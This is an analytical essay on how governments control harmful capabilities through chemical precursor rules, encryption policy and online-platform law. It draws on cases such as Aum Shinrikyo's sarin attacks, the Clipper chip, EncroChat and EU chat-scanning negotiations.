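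Some precursors also come from very few producers. Correctional News reported in *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* that only nine factories in the world made ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, the cold-remedy ingredients that traffickers turn into methamphetamine. But far more businesses sell precursors further down the supply chain. A garden centre may stock an explosives precursor without its staff knowing that it is one.

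### What the police knew about Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious sect that recruited chemists and built its own nerve-gas plant. Its members released sarin, a nerve gas, in Matsumoto on 27 June 1994, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995 they released it on five Tokyo subway trains, killing 14 and injuring more than 6,000. In the nine months between the attacks, the police charged nobody in the sect with the first one. Investigators suspected Aum for much of that time, so the lack of charges was not simply a failure of attribution.

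According to the profile *Kōno Yoshiyuki*, local police at first wrongly settled on Kōno, a Matsumoto resident, as the culprit, although he had made the first emergency call and then spent a month in hospital. The police were also tracing the chemicals during this time. Schreiber (2026), in *Could the Aum Supreme Truth's deadly attack on the Tokyo subway have been averted?*, cites a police reporter who credited the Nagano force with linking purchases of sarin ingredients to an Aum front company within a month.

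Takashi Kakimi, who headed the criminal bureau of the National Police Agency, published a book about the case in 2025. According to a review of the book, *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, the police knew about the purchases by early August. They had also noticed that one of the injured was a judge hearing a lawsuit involving Aum. Kakimi gave further dates in an interview with The Asahi Shimbun, *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to 'go on the offensive'* (2025).

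| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June 1994 | Aum releases sarin in Matsumoto |
| Late July or early August | Police trace purchases of sarin ingredients to Aum |
| 7 October | The national agency orders soil tests near an Aum site |
| 16 November | A police laboratory reports traces of sarin in the soil |
| 25 November | Kakimi's bureau plans a search with 600 investigators |
| 15 December | Senior officials decide that a search would be premature |
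| 1 January 1995 | A national newspaper reports the soil results on its front page |
| 24 February | The bureau decides to search in early March, with about 3,000 investigators |
| 28 February | Aum members abduct a man in Tokyo, which brings in the Tokyo police |
| 17 March | National and Tokyo police settle on 22 March for the search |
| 20 March | Aum releases sarin in the Tokyo subway |

The police therefore had the purchase records more than seven months before the Tokyo attack, and the soil results four months before it. Several things held them back. Only three prefectural forces had a case that gave them jurisdiction over Aum, and the large Tokyo force was not one of them. Senior officers worried that a raid on a sarin plant would kill their own people. Kakimi also said that they lacked the evidence to arrest suspects in the two unlawful confinement cases they planned to base the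 search on.

Japan had no specific law against possessing sarin, so the police needed a confinement case even though they had found traces of nerve gas. When they searched, their warrant was for the Tokyo abduction. *Day 1*, part of a day-by-day log of the investigation, notes that Aum appeared to have bought all the seized chemicals legally. A law against possessing sarin, or against buying its ingredients without a good reason, might have given the police grounds to search months earlier. According to *Day 41*, a later entry, such a law took effect on 1 May 1995, six weeks after the subway attack.

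The threat of enforcement seems to have made things worse. Japan's Ministry of Justice, in *地下鉄サリン事件* ("The subway sarin attack"), concludes that Shoko Asahara, the sect's leader, ordered the Tokyo attack to prevent an imminent police search. Newspapers had been reporting on the investigation since January, and Asahara may also have had inside information, since six members of the Tokyo police belonged to the sect. Kakimi told The Japan Times (2025), "We were completely behind." Japan eventually hanged Asahara in 2018.

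An earlier control on sales might have exposed Aum before Matsumoto, but only if it covered businesses, because the sect bought through front companies. A rule that covered only sales to private individuals would have missed it. A rule requiring suppliers to ask unfamiliar companies what they made, and to report poor answers, would have had a better chance of exposing the sect. Investigators could have compared such a report with other warnings. For example, a US Senate staff timeline hosted by the Federation of American Scientists records that two Aum members pleaded guilty in Australia in September 1993 to carrying dangerous chemicals on an aircraft.

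But a suspicious-purchase report helps only if someone acts on it. By November 1994 the Japanese police had better evidence than any shopkeeper could have given them, and they still waited to act. The case for sales controls is therefore stronger for the period before the Matsumoto attack, when the police had little reason to look at Aum's chemicals, than for the months after it.

### How the European Union controls explosives precursors

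The European Union's first rules on explosives precursors applied from September 2014. Each country could ban sales to the public, require a licence or have the seller register the buyer. Attackers still used home-made explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, and Manchester and Parsons Green in 2017. In its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018), the European Commission admitted that the controls had not been enough. Criminals were buying online or in countries with looser rules, and registration did not deter them. Companies could also buy chemicals they had no professional need for, a gap that Aum's front companies would have used.

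The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) replaced those rules and has applied since February 2021. Members of the public may not buy, import, possess or use chemicals on its restricted list above a set concentration unless their country offers licences and they hold one. Countries can no longer merely register buyers of these chemicals. Chemicals on a second list remain on open sale, but sellers must report suspicious purchases.

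Shops in at least 16 EU member states must refuse to sell restricted products to members of the public, according to the national measures listed in the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025). Eight other states, including Sweden and the Netherlands, license buyers, though some of their schemes cover only a few substances. Applicants must explain why they need the product and pass a security screening, which includes a criminal background check, EUbusiness reported. The shop then checks the buyer's licence and identity before selling the product.

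If a customer says he is buying for a company, the shop has to ask for the company's details, its line of business and how it will use the product. Wholesalers have to tell the shops they supply which products the rules cover, so the staff should know to ask. Online marketplaces also have to help their sellers make these checks.

The shop must report a purchase or attempted purchase if there are reasonable grounds for suspicion, such as a buyer who cannot say what the product is for, refuses to show identification or insists on paying in an unusual way. The report must reach a national contact point, usually in the police, within 24 hours. Businesses must report significant thefts and disappearances just as quickly, because a thief avoids the checks on buyers.

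Reports do sometimes lead to arrests. In April 2015, under the earlier rules, staff at a German shop told the police about a couple who had bought a precursor under a false name. Police searched the couple's home in Oberursel, near Frankfurt, and found a pipe bomb. The authorities cancelled a cycle race the next day because they feared the couple meant to attack it. A court later convicted the husband of weapons and explosives offences, but did not find it proved that he had planned an attack. As is typical of early intervention, the police found the bomb before anyone was hurt, but its purpose remains uncertain because it was never used.

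A single case is weak evidence of how often reports are useful. The regulation scheduled an evaluation for February 2026 (EU Monitor, *Regulation 2019/1148*, 2019), and the Commission was still working on it in November 2025. Even in a thorough evaluation, it will be hard to measure how many attacks the rules prevented, because attacks are so rare that a few quiet years could be the result of the rules, other police work or luck.

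The drawbacks are easier to judge, and they look modest. Most shoppers never want a restricted product, and many of those who do can use a weaker one. A false report means an innocent customer gets a phone call or a visit from the police, which is unpleasant but much less serious than an arrest. Hobbyists bear more of the burden, especially in countries with an outright ban, where an amateur chemist cannot get a restricted product however good the reason.

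### The United States: a fertiliser rule and a lapsed programme

In April 1995, a month after the Tokyo attack, Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb made largely from ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser. After-the-fact enforcement was fast and successful, but it came too late for the victims. A state trooper stopped McVeigh for a missing number plate about 90 minutes after the explosion, the FBI linked him to the truck within days, and the government executed him in 2001.

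Congress took until 2007 to order the Department of Homeland Security to register buyers and sellers of ammonium nitrate. The department proposed detailed rules in 2011 but had not issued final ones by 2023. Farmers buy the fertiliser by the tonne, so a large order alone is weak evidence of misuse. The proposed rules would have fallen mainly on farmers and rural dealers. The European Union's ban on ammonium nitrate for the general public is less burdensome because it exempts farmers.

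The federal government did more to protect places that hold large stocks. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which began in 2007, required high-risk sites to meet 18 security standards on matters such as fences, access and cyber security. *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts about 3,200 such sites, or 7% of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities. Inspectors found unmonitored alarms, badly labelled hazardous chemicals and missing background checks.

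The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. Axios (2023) reported that the House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate just before the summer break. The lapse was therefore hardly a considered decision to do without the programme. The authority had still not been renewed in September 2026, and each site now chooses its own security measures. The agency that ran the programme offers voluntary help, but its active staff for chemical security fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years.

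When GAO interviewed companies, the loss they most regretted was the government's check of their workers against the terrorist watchlist, a list companies cannot see. The programme had vetted about 500,000 people and identified 13 who were on the list. It cost the government about $500,000 a year for eight years, or $8 for each person vetted and about $300,000 for each match. That seems cheap if even one of the 13 intended to sabotage a plant or steal from it, but being on the watchlist does not prove such a plan, and GAO does not say what the 13 intended.

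GAO recommended a voluntary version of the check. The department refused, partly because it no longer had the legal framework for it. GAO interviewed only six companies, so their enthusiasm may not be typical, but it's still unusual for regulated firms to want a control back.

Nobody knows how much security the country lost when the programme lapsed. The agency had not assessed the effects by June 2026, and it no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that GAO could analyse. The absence of a major attack since 2023 is weak evidence that the programme was unnecessary, because such attacks were already extremely rare while it was running.

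### Methamphetamine in 1995

Drug precursors are easier to study because millions of people buy drugs, so researchers can see a change in supply within weeks from prices, hospital admissions and arrests.

In mid-1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two suppliers that had provided more than half of the precursors for the country's methamphetamine. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) treated the closures as a natural experiment, comparing drug prices and Californian records of hospital admissions, treatment and arrests from the months before and after. Use of the drug had been rising, so a sudden fall just after the closures was probably a result of them.

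As a result, the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. But the study found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, so the policy would have been disappointing if its main purpose had been to reduce burglary.

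The effect did not last, because producers found other sources. The price returned to its original level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly returned to theirs within 18. The action Dobkin and Nicosia studied was one of the most successful ever taken against an illegal drug's supply, so most others have probably done less. Still, a year of fewer hospital admissions had some value, and the action inconvenienced lawful users little because it targeted two firms instead of everyone who buys cold medicine.

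Later laws did affect people buying cold medicine. American states began to restrict over-the-counter medicines containing pseudoephedrine, and Congress followed in March 2006 with a national law, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Methamphetamine*. Buyers now have to ask at the counter, show identification and accept a limit on how much they can buy.

States passed these laws at different times, so *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) could compare states that had already passed one with states that had not. The laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%, but the study found no evidence that consumption changed. The most likely explanation is that the laws closed small home laboratories, while large trafficking organisations supplied most of the drug and bought their chemicals elsewhere.

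Closing home laboratories is beneficial because they catch fire and poison the children who live in them. It is harder to say whether this justifies the burden on people who need cold medicine, because crime statistics do not include their lost time and untreated colds. Restricting pharmacy sales, at least, seems to have been the wrong way to reduce drug use. Correctional News, drawing on an investigation by the Oregonian newspaper, made a more hopeful case for controls at the few factories that produce the ingredients.

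### Suppliers who change the chemical

A chemist can often get around controls at the factory by starting from a different chemical. Suppliers can see from a list of controlled chemicals exactly which ones to avoid. A European Commission paper on drug precursors describes a rapid increase in "designer precursors", which have no known lawful use except in research. Suppliers create these chemicals to sell products that are not yet on the list.

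Regulators then have to catch up. The European Union's drugs agency announced controls on nine more precursors, eight of them used to make a family of synthetic stimulants (EUDA, 2026). The agency had assessed the chemicals in 2025 and the controls applied from 18 September 2026, so a supplier who followed the process had months to prepare a replacement.

Controls on the precursors of fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind most American overdose deaths in recent years, have followed a similar course. United Nations member states put two of its main precursors under international control in 2017. Traffickers moved to substitutes, and in 2022 the member states added three more chemicals. American overdose deaths have since fallen sharply, but researchers disagree about how much of the fall came from a shortage of precursors.

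The European Union now wants to stop listing designer precursors one at a time. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 to merge the two existing drug-precursor laws into one that can adapt faster. The Brussels Times reported in November 2026 that two committees of the European Parliament had backed the plan by 85 votes to four (*EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade*, 2026). The plan would ban designer precursors, with safeguards for legitimate research, and require online marketplaces to check that sellers are authorised before their listings appear.

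A ban of this kind affects hardly any lawful users. The difficulty is writing a definition that covers chemicals nobody has made yet without also covering a pharmaceutical company's new ingredient.

### Why a market recovers and an attacker may not

A shortage in a drug market raises the price, which rewards anyone who finds a new source. Thousands of customers in effect pay for the search, and once one producer succeeds, others can copy the method. Terrorists have no customers to fund such a search, and few people are looking for a way round the control. Each extra enquiry also gives a seller another chance to become suspicious.

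Suppose each purchase has a one-in-five chance of prompting a report that leads the police to the buyer. An attacker who needs three purchases then has a 49% chance of being caught (1 − 0.8³), if the chances are independent. If nobody takes over the plot, reporting prevents about half of such attacks. If a hundred drug producers each make the same three purchases, the police also catch about 49 of them. But the remaining 51 can charge more and expand, and newcomers replace those in prison, so the supply may almost recover within a few months.

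Delay is also more useful against attackers than against drug producers. Four months without a key ingredient only raises drug prices for that time, but it gives the police four months to find a plot, and some plotters will quarrel or lose interest.

This is mostly an argument from theory, since the good data come from drug markets and attacks are too rare for a comparable study. Attackers also switch methods. The Commission found in 2018 that terrorists were developing new recipes and techniques, at least partly to get round the European controls. They can also attack without explosives, as in Nice in 2016, when a man killed 86 people with a lorry. A control on precursors saves lives only if the attackers it keeps from making bombs give up, get caught or turn to something less deadly. Many probably do, because a knife usually kills fewer people than a bomb, but counting prevented bombings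 overstates the benefit.

Aum fits neither pattern well. It had no drug customers to finance its nerve gas, but it had money, chemists, front companies and years to work, so it could have replaced a lost supplier much as a trafficker does. Sales limits would probably have slowed such a group but not stopped it. Reports from suppliers could have done more if they had reached police who were able and willing to search.

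## Encryption: why most democracies left strong ciphers legal

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Many online services encrypt their customers' data but hold the keys themselves, so they can read it and pass it to the police. With end-to-end encryption, only the devices at each end hold the keys. The sender's phone scrambles a message, the company carries it without being able to read it, and the recipient's phone unscrambles it. WhatsApp and Signal both work this way, so neither company can provide readable copies of a suspect's messages, even if a court orders it to.

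Encryption mostly helps criminals by hiding what they do, which lowers *p*, the chance of punishment, whereas guns and explosives injure people directly. It also prevents a great deal of crime, because the same mathematics protects bank transfers, medical records and the messages of a woman hiding from a violent husband. Most proposed controls on encryption would apply in advance, like a sales limit on a chemical, but they are meant to support after-the-fact enforcement by keeping evidence readable for the police, rather than to stop an attack.

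### Export limits and the Clipper chip

Until the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. They could usually sell software abroad only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. That allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys, few enough that in 1995 a French student with 120 workstations found one by trial and error in eight days. American companies were therefore selling foreign customers encryption weak enough for a student to break, while foreign competitors were free to sell stronger encryption.

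The export limits probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products by some years, which helped intelligence agencies. They also weakened security long after they ended. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites, including those of the White House and the FBI, still accepted the old export-grade keys. An attacker could trick a visitor's browser into using one of these keys and then break the encryption.

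Inside the country, the government instead proposed the Clipper chip in 1993, a device for encrypting phone calls that would let the police listen in with a warrant. It used key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the key. According to Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, the chip's central feature was that each encrypted conversation began with a copy of its own key, locked with another key known to the government.

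The chip put this copy in a Law Enforcement Access Field, along with the chip's serial number and a checksum. The checksum was a short number that the receiving chip used to test whether the field was genuine. To listen to a call, the police would read the serial number and take it with their warrant to two government agencies, each of which held half of that chip's key. Unlocking the conversation required both halves, so no single corrupt official could listen in.

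Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, published a way round this in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994). The checksum was only 16 bits long, so a random string had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing the test. A user could keep generating false fields until the receiving chip accepted one, which took about 42 minutes on average on the prototype. The two users could then talk normally using the government's cipher, and the police would find a useless key. The flaw didn't let outsiders eavesdrop, as The New York Times (1994) reported.

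AT&T objected that Blaze had tested a related card meant for email and stored files. In an article archived by EFF, a digital-rights group, the company's spokesman argued that Clipper users could not get at the access field. Few people would also be willing to wait 42 minutes to make a phone call. NIST (1994), the standards agency behind the scheme, replied that the design still gave users very secure communications while allowing lawful wiretaps. It also stressed that private users were free not to use it.

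That was a bigger weakness than the checksum. A drug dealer who knew that Clipper phones came with a government key could buy another phone or download PGP, a free encryption program available since 1991. Foreign buyers had little reason to want a phone that American agencies could unlock. The government also kept the cipher secret, so outside experts could not examine it. Few people bought the phones, and the government gave up on the scheme within about three years.

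Compulsory escrow would have closed the gap left by the voluntary scheme, but it would have meant banning software that people already had and could copy for free. It might also have been unconstitutional. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program and sued in 1995 because the government required a licence before he could publish it. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel ruled, two to one, that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment.

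The appeal court withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing took place. The case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the point, so Bernstein's victory is a weaker precedent than people often assume. Under the new rules, from January 2000, companies could export strong consumer products after a single review, and programmers could publish source code by notifying the government. France had restricted the use of strong encryption even at home, but it lifted most of its limits in 1999.

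### Keys under doormats

The argument returned when Apple and WhatsApp began to encrypt ordinary people's phones and messages by default. Police asked for exceptional access, a way for companies to unlock data for an investigator with a warrant. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and 13 other security researchers, including Blaze, argued that any such system would create weaknesses that others could exploit.

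Requiring companies to give governments access to encrypted messages would create three technical problems. Good messaging apps delete each key soon after use, so a thief who steals a phone's keys today cannot read last year's messages. An access system would have to keep those keys or copies of them. It would also make the software more complex, and complex security software tends to contain mistakes. Finally, whoever held the master keys would become an extremely attractive target for attackers. The requirement would also create a political problem, because a company that built access for the FBI would find it hard to refuse the same access to China.

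The police can reasonably reply that societies have long accepted searches with a warrant. A British government spokesperson said in 2026 that a judge can already authorise access to a suspect's home, car or post. Technology companies also already guard very dangerous secrets. Someone who stole the key that Apple uses to approve software updates could do enormous damage, yet nobody proposes to abolish updates. In 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested that a company could silently add an investigator to a suspect's chat, which would leave the encryption itself intact.

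Critics answered that this would still require the app to lie to its users about who was in the conversation. The comparison with updates is better, but a few trusted employees use an update key rarely, whereas thousands of police forces would want access every day. No one has shown that a company could run such a system safely at that scale, but the researchers could not prove that it was impossible, and they asked the police for a detailed design to test.

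Wiretap systems offer some evidence that outsiders can exploit access built for police. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders tapped more than 100 phones on the Vodafone network in Greece, including the prime minister's, by switching on a feature designed for police interception. Vodafone had not bought the feature, which came switched off in its equipment.

A larger case came to light in 2024, when American officials said that hackers working for China had broken into at least nine telecoms companies. In this campaign, known as Salt Typhoon, the hackers stole call records and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. Chinese intelligence could have used the surveillance information to learn which of its people the FBI was watching. Officials then advised politicians and others at high risk to use end-to-end encrypted apps, which the FBI had complained about for a decade.

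Salt Typhoon is good evidence that foreign spies will target police access systems and sometimes reach them, but it is weaker evidence about exceptional access to encrypted messages. The hackers got into the companies' networks mainly through poorly protected equipment, and they would have stolen many of the call records even if no wiretap system had existed. A well-designed store of decryption keys could be better protected than an old phone network, though it would also contain more valuable secrets.

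### What the police did instead

Encryption hides what people write but not necessarily the metadata, such as whom they write to, when and from where. Phone companies can supply location records, and many messaging companies can list a suspect's contacts. Some services, however, keep almost nothing. When an American grand jury demanded a user's records from Signal in 2016, the company could provide only the date the account was created and the date it last connected.

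Police can also read messages on the phone itself, where the messages have to be unscrambled for the user. After a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software to help unlock one attacker's phone. The FBI dropped the case when an outside firm found another way to unlock it. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that FBI staff had not consulted all of the bureau's specialists before going to court.

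In Britain, a suspect who refuses a lawful demand for a password can go to prison for up to two years, or five in cases involving national security or child abuse. Someone who would get 20 years for what is on their phone has little reason to comply.

It is hard to know how many investigations encryption still defeats. The FBI used to say it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 devices in one year. In 2018 it admitted it had counted many devices more than once, and The Washington Post reported that the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

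Police have had the most success by breaking into whole services. EncroChat sold modified phones with a code that wiped them in an emergency. Each phone cost about €1,000, plus €1,500 for six months' use. French police found the company's servers in France and used them to send the phones software that copied users' messages. They read the messages for more than two months in 2020 before the company noticed and told its customers to throw their phones away.

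In the ANOM operation, the police supplied the phones. The FBI had shut down a similar company in 2018, and an informant who had been developing a replacement offered it to the bureau. Criminals sold the phones to one another without knowing that each message included a hidden key, which let the police read a copy. Europol, the European Union's police agency, published these results for the two operations.

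| | EncroChat | ANOM |
|---|---|---|
| Size | More than 60,000 users | About 12,000 phones |
| Messages read | 115 million conversations | 27 million messages |
| Arrests | 6,558 by June 2023 | More than 800 by June 2021 |
| Money | Nearly €900 million seized or frozen | More than $48 million in cash and cryptocurrency |
| Cocaine seized | 103.5 tonnes | More than 8 tonnes |

The EncroChat figures cover three years of investigations, while those for ANOM stop at the first wave of raids, so the table doesn't show which operation was better. Arrests also don't always lead to convictions. But in Britain alone, police said that EncroChat messages helped them avert more than 200 threats to life, so the operation did more than punish crimes after the event.

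Police could sometimes identify users easily, because people who trusted their phones were careless. Merseyside Police identified one dealer, Carl Stewart, from the finger and palm prints in a photograph he had sent of his hand holding a block of Stilton cheese. He was sentenced to 13 and a half years in prison.

The drug trade seems to have recovered, much as the methamphetamine market did after 1995. European Union countries seized a record 419 tonnes of cocaine in 2023. Seizures depend on police effort as well as supply, but that figure would be surprising if the police operation against EncroChat had severely weakened the traffickers.

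### Challenges to the evidence

Defendants across Europe have challenged this evidence, partly because France treats the workings of its EncroChat software as a defence secret. Experts working for the defendants can't easily check whether the software copied every message correctly if nobody will explain how it worked.

Most courts have nonetheless accepted the messages. British law generally bars prosecutors from using communications intercepted in transit, but in 2021 the Court of Appeal in London allowed the messages because it decided that the French had copied them from storage on the phones. The European Union's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that German prosecutors could request the data from France without a judge's prior approval if German law would let them do so in a similar domestic case. It added that courts must disregard such evidence if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively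 and it is likely to have a decisive influence on the verdict.

In Australia, defendants argued that police had used ANOM to intercept messages without the proper warrants. Parliament responded in December 2024 with a law confirming that the police had not intercepted anything, and the High Court upheld it in 2025. The prosecutions survived, but when legislators settle a legal dispute after the arrests, police have less reason to get the right warrants in future cases.

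### Why criminals bought special phones

These operations depended heavily on criminals gathering on a single service. French police estimated that more than 90% of EncroChat's users in France were involved in crime. If that held everywhere, the police copied the messages of some 54,000 criminals and 6,000 innocent people. If the same 54,000 criminals had used WhatsApp, which has about three billion users, they would have been roughly one user in 55,000, and no court in a democracy would be likely to approve copying everyone's messages to find them.

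Criminals paid for EncroChat phones instead of using a free app because the phones needed no registered number and could wipe themselves, and because a smuggler has to use whatever his suppliers use. Many kept paying for such services even after the risk of police breaking in became obvious. When police broke into another service, Sky ECC, in 2021, some of its customers moved to ANOM. European police took down two more such networks, Ghost and Matrix, in 2024.

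These successes can't last for ever. Europol has warned that criminals are spreading across more, smaller tools, which means more work for fewer arrests. If criminals move to mainstream apps, the police will have to go back to hacking one suspect's phone at a time, which is slower but much easier to defend in court. The successes have also been mainly against organised crime. Someone planning an attack alone has nobody to coordinate with and doesn't need a €1,000 phone, and people who abuse children often contact them on apps the children already use.

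### Britain's order to Apple

Apple is a clear control point for data that people store with it. By default, it holds the keys to a customer's iCloud backups and can give the police their contents. An optional feature called Advanced Data Protection moves the keys for backups, photos and most other files to the customer's devices, so Apple can no longer read that data.

The British government gave Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order to maintain its ability to help with investigations. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering new users in Britain Advanced Data Protection, its optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud, according to Six Colors' *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (2026). Existing users will also have to turn it off to keep their accounts, but Apple had set no deadline by late November 2026. Britain reportedly withdrew one notice and issued another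 that covered only British users, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), from the volunteer-run site anoni.net. Apple filed a new complaint in August 2026, according to Ingham's *Apple lodges fresh legal challenge over UK data access order* (2026).

For nearly two years the government refused to confirm that any notice existed, arguing that confirmation would harm national security. Three judges of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal rejected this argument on 19 November 2026 in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026). They found that Britain's enemies would learn nothing from confirmation that they couldn't already learn from the press. The notice's contents remain secret. The judges have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful and expect to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

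The British government says that Apple has helped catch criminals for years and that its secret notice to the company "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). That is a fair point about the default setting, which most people never change. Apple replies that it has never built a backdoor and never will, and it questions whether the law lets ministers decide what security a company may sell.

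The notice will be useful mainly against suspects careless enough to back up evidence to iCloud. A careful criminal can switch off backups, but lawful users lose the option of a backup that hackers couldn't read even if they broke into Apple's servers. The police may still gain a good deal, because plenty of criminals are careless, as Stewart was. Without figures on how often police use iCloud backups to solve serious cases, it is impossible to say whether that gain justifies the loss to lawful users.

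### Scanning messages for child abuse

Child abuse is the hardest case for leaving encryption unrestricted. Metadata and device searches usually require a suspect, and the police often don't know that a child is being abused until a company finds an image and reports it. Neither the abuse nor the spread of the pictures can be undone. Companies can find known images by matching them against a database, but they can't do this on their servers when messages are end-to-end encrypted.

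In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that included client-side scanning, in which software on the phone checks messages before encrypting them. The European Parliament rejected scanning of encrypted messages, and the member states did too after years of argument, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). Critics point out that software that can search every phone for abuse images could also search for banned political material if a government changed the list of what to search for.

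An interim EU rule allows companies to scan messages voluntarily until 3 April 2028, but end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal are exempt, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo as the companies that do this scanning.

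Negotiators are now trying to agree on a permanent law. They were far apart in November, according to a leaked German diplomatic cable summarised in anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). At least nine governments want companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Parliament wants to limit searches to known images in specific users' accounts, and to require a judge's approval in advance.

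Child-protection groups think Parliament's version would miss too many children. A search that requires a suspect cannot produce the first lead, and checking for known images does not reveal a child whose abuse is happening now. A coalition of children's rights groups wants a permanent legal basis for detection that also covers grooming. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk without a quick agreement (O'Keeffe 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). Ireland's Children's Rights Alliance wants lasting protections that are balanced against privacy (Murphy 2026, *Ireland urged to push permanent EU online child sexual abuse detection rules*).

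Privacy advocates object to searching people who are not under suspicion. The German Bar Association argues that mass surveillance does not become lawful because a company carries it out voluntarily, and it worries about messages between lawyers and clients. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, campaigns against the law.

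The number of false alarms depends on what companies scan for. Matching known child abuse images produces few, but software that looks for new images or grooming can only estimate whether a message is abusive. If it wrongly flagged one innocent message in 10,000, it would flag 100,000 out of every billion. The people checking them would see some of the messages that most deserve privacy, such as teenagers' private pictures or a parent's photo for a doctor.

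By late November the negotiators had provisionally left end-to-end encrypted messages out of the law. On 1 December the French news outlet Contexte published a proposal from Ireland, which chairs the governments' side of the talks, to drop the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could let companies introduce client-side scanning. Signal could presumably still decline to scan, so the effect would depend on which companies chose to scan.

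The next negotiating session is scheduled for 8 December 2026. From 1 February 2027, companies that scan under the interim rule will have to publish how many matches they find and how many are wrong, according to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026). If the negotiators agree on the permanent rules on schedule, they will do so less than two months before those figures are due.

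## Online platforms: from removing abusive images to banning tools that make them

Most social networks can read what their users post, so encryption doesn't stop them from finding and removing abusive images. These include child sexual abuse material, intimate pictures shared without consent, and footage of killings posted to celebrate them. At first, American law left victims to pursue whoever had posted the images. Later, victims gained ways to demand their removal, and companies began to block known images automatically. AI tools can now produce new abusive images on request, and legislators have started to regulate the tools as well.

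### Immunity for hosts

In 1995 a New York court decided that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. A federal court had earlier ruled in favour of CompuServe, a rival that did not review posts. The safest policy for a company was therefore not to review or remove posts at all.

Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under it, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of what its users write, and a service can remove material it finds objectionable without losing this protection. Users remain liable for their own posts.

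Enforcing the law after the fact depends heavily on finding the person responsible, as Kenneth Zeran of Seattle discovered. Days after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, someone used AOL to advertise T-shirts that mocked the victims and gave Zeran's phone number. Abusive calls soon came every couple of minutes. AOL removed the first advertisement but new ones appeared, and Zeran said the company had kept too few records to identify the culprit. He sued AOL, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that Section 230 protected the company even after he had reported the posts. The judges reasoned that if a complaint were enough to create liability, companies would delete almost anything anyone complained about, because they could not investigate every case.

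Section 230 has never protected companies from federal criminal law, so they could not legally keep child abuse images online once they knew about them. They had to report the images they found but did not have to search for them. Adults whose former partners posted intimate pictures of them had less legal protection, since they often had no claim against the website.

Victims could go to the police, and by 2025 all 50 American states had made it a crime to share intimate images without consent. But British figures suggest that criminal law alone does little for most victims. Refuge, a domestic abuse charity, obtained data from 24 police forces in England and Wales, which recorded 13,860 intimate-image offences between January 2019 and July 2022. Only 4% led to a charge or a summons, though the law may have deterred other people from posting such images.

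### Notice and takedown

Copyright owners had more recourse, because Section 230 does not shield platforms from intellectual property claims. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a host avoids damages for a user's infringement if it removes the file promptly after a valid complaint. If the user objects, the host restores the file after 10 to 14 working days unless the complainant sues. The European Union adopted a broader rule in 2000, under which hosts could lose their immunity if they knowingly left any kind of illegal material online.

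Some American victims used copyright law to get intimate pictures removed. This worked for selfies, because whoever takes a photograph normally owns the copyright, but it was little help to someone whose partner had taken the picture.

In 2024 researchers at the University of Michigan, led by Li Qiwei, tested how much the legal duty matters. They posted 50 AI-generated nude pictures of invented women on X (formerly Twitter) and reported half as copyright infringements and half under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright within 25 hours, but after three weeks it had removed none of the others. The test was small and covered one company, but both groups contained the same kind of picture, so the difference almost certainly came from how the researchers reported them.

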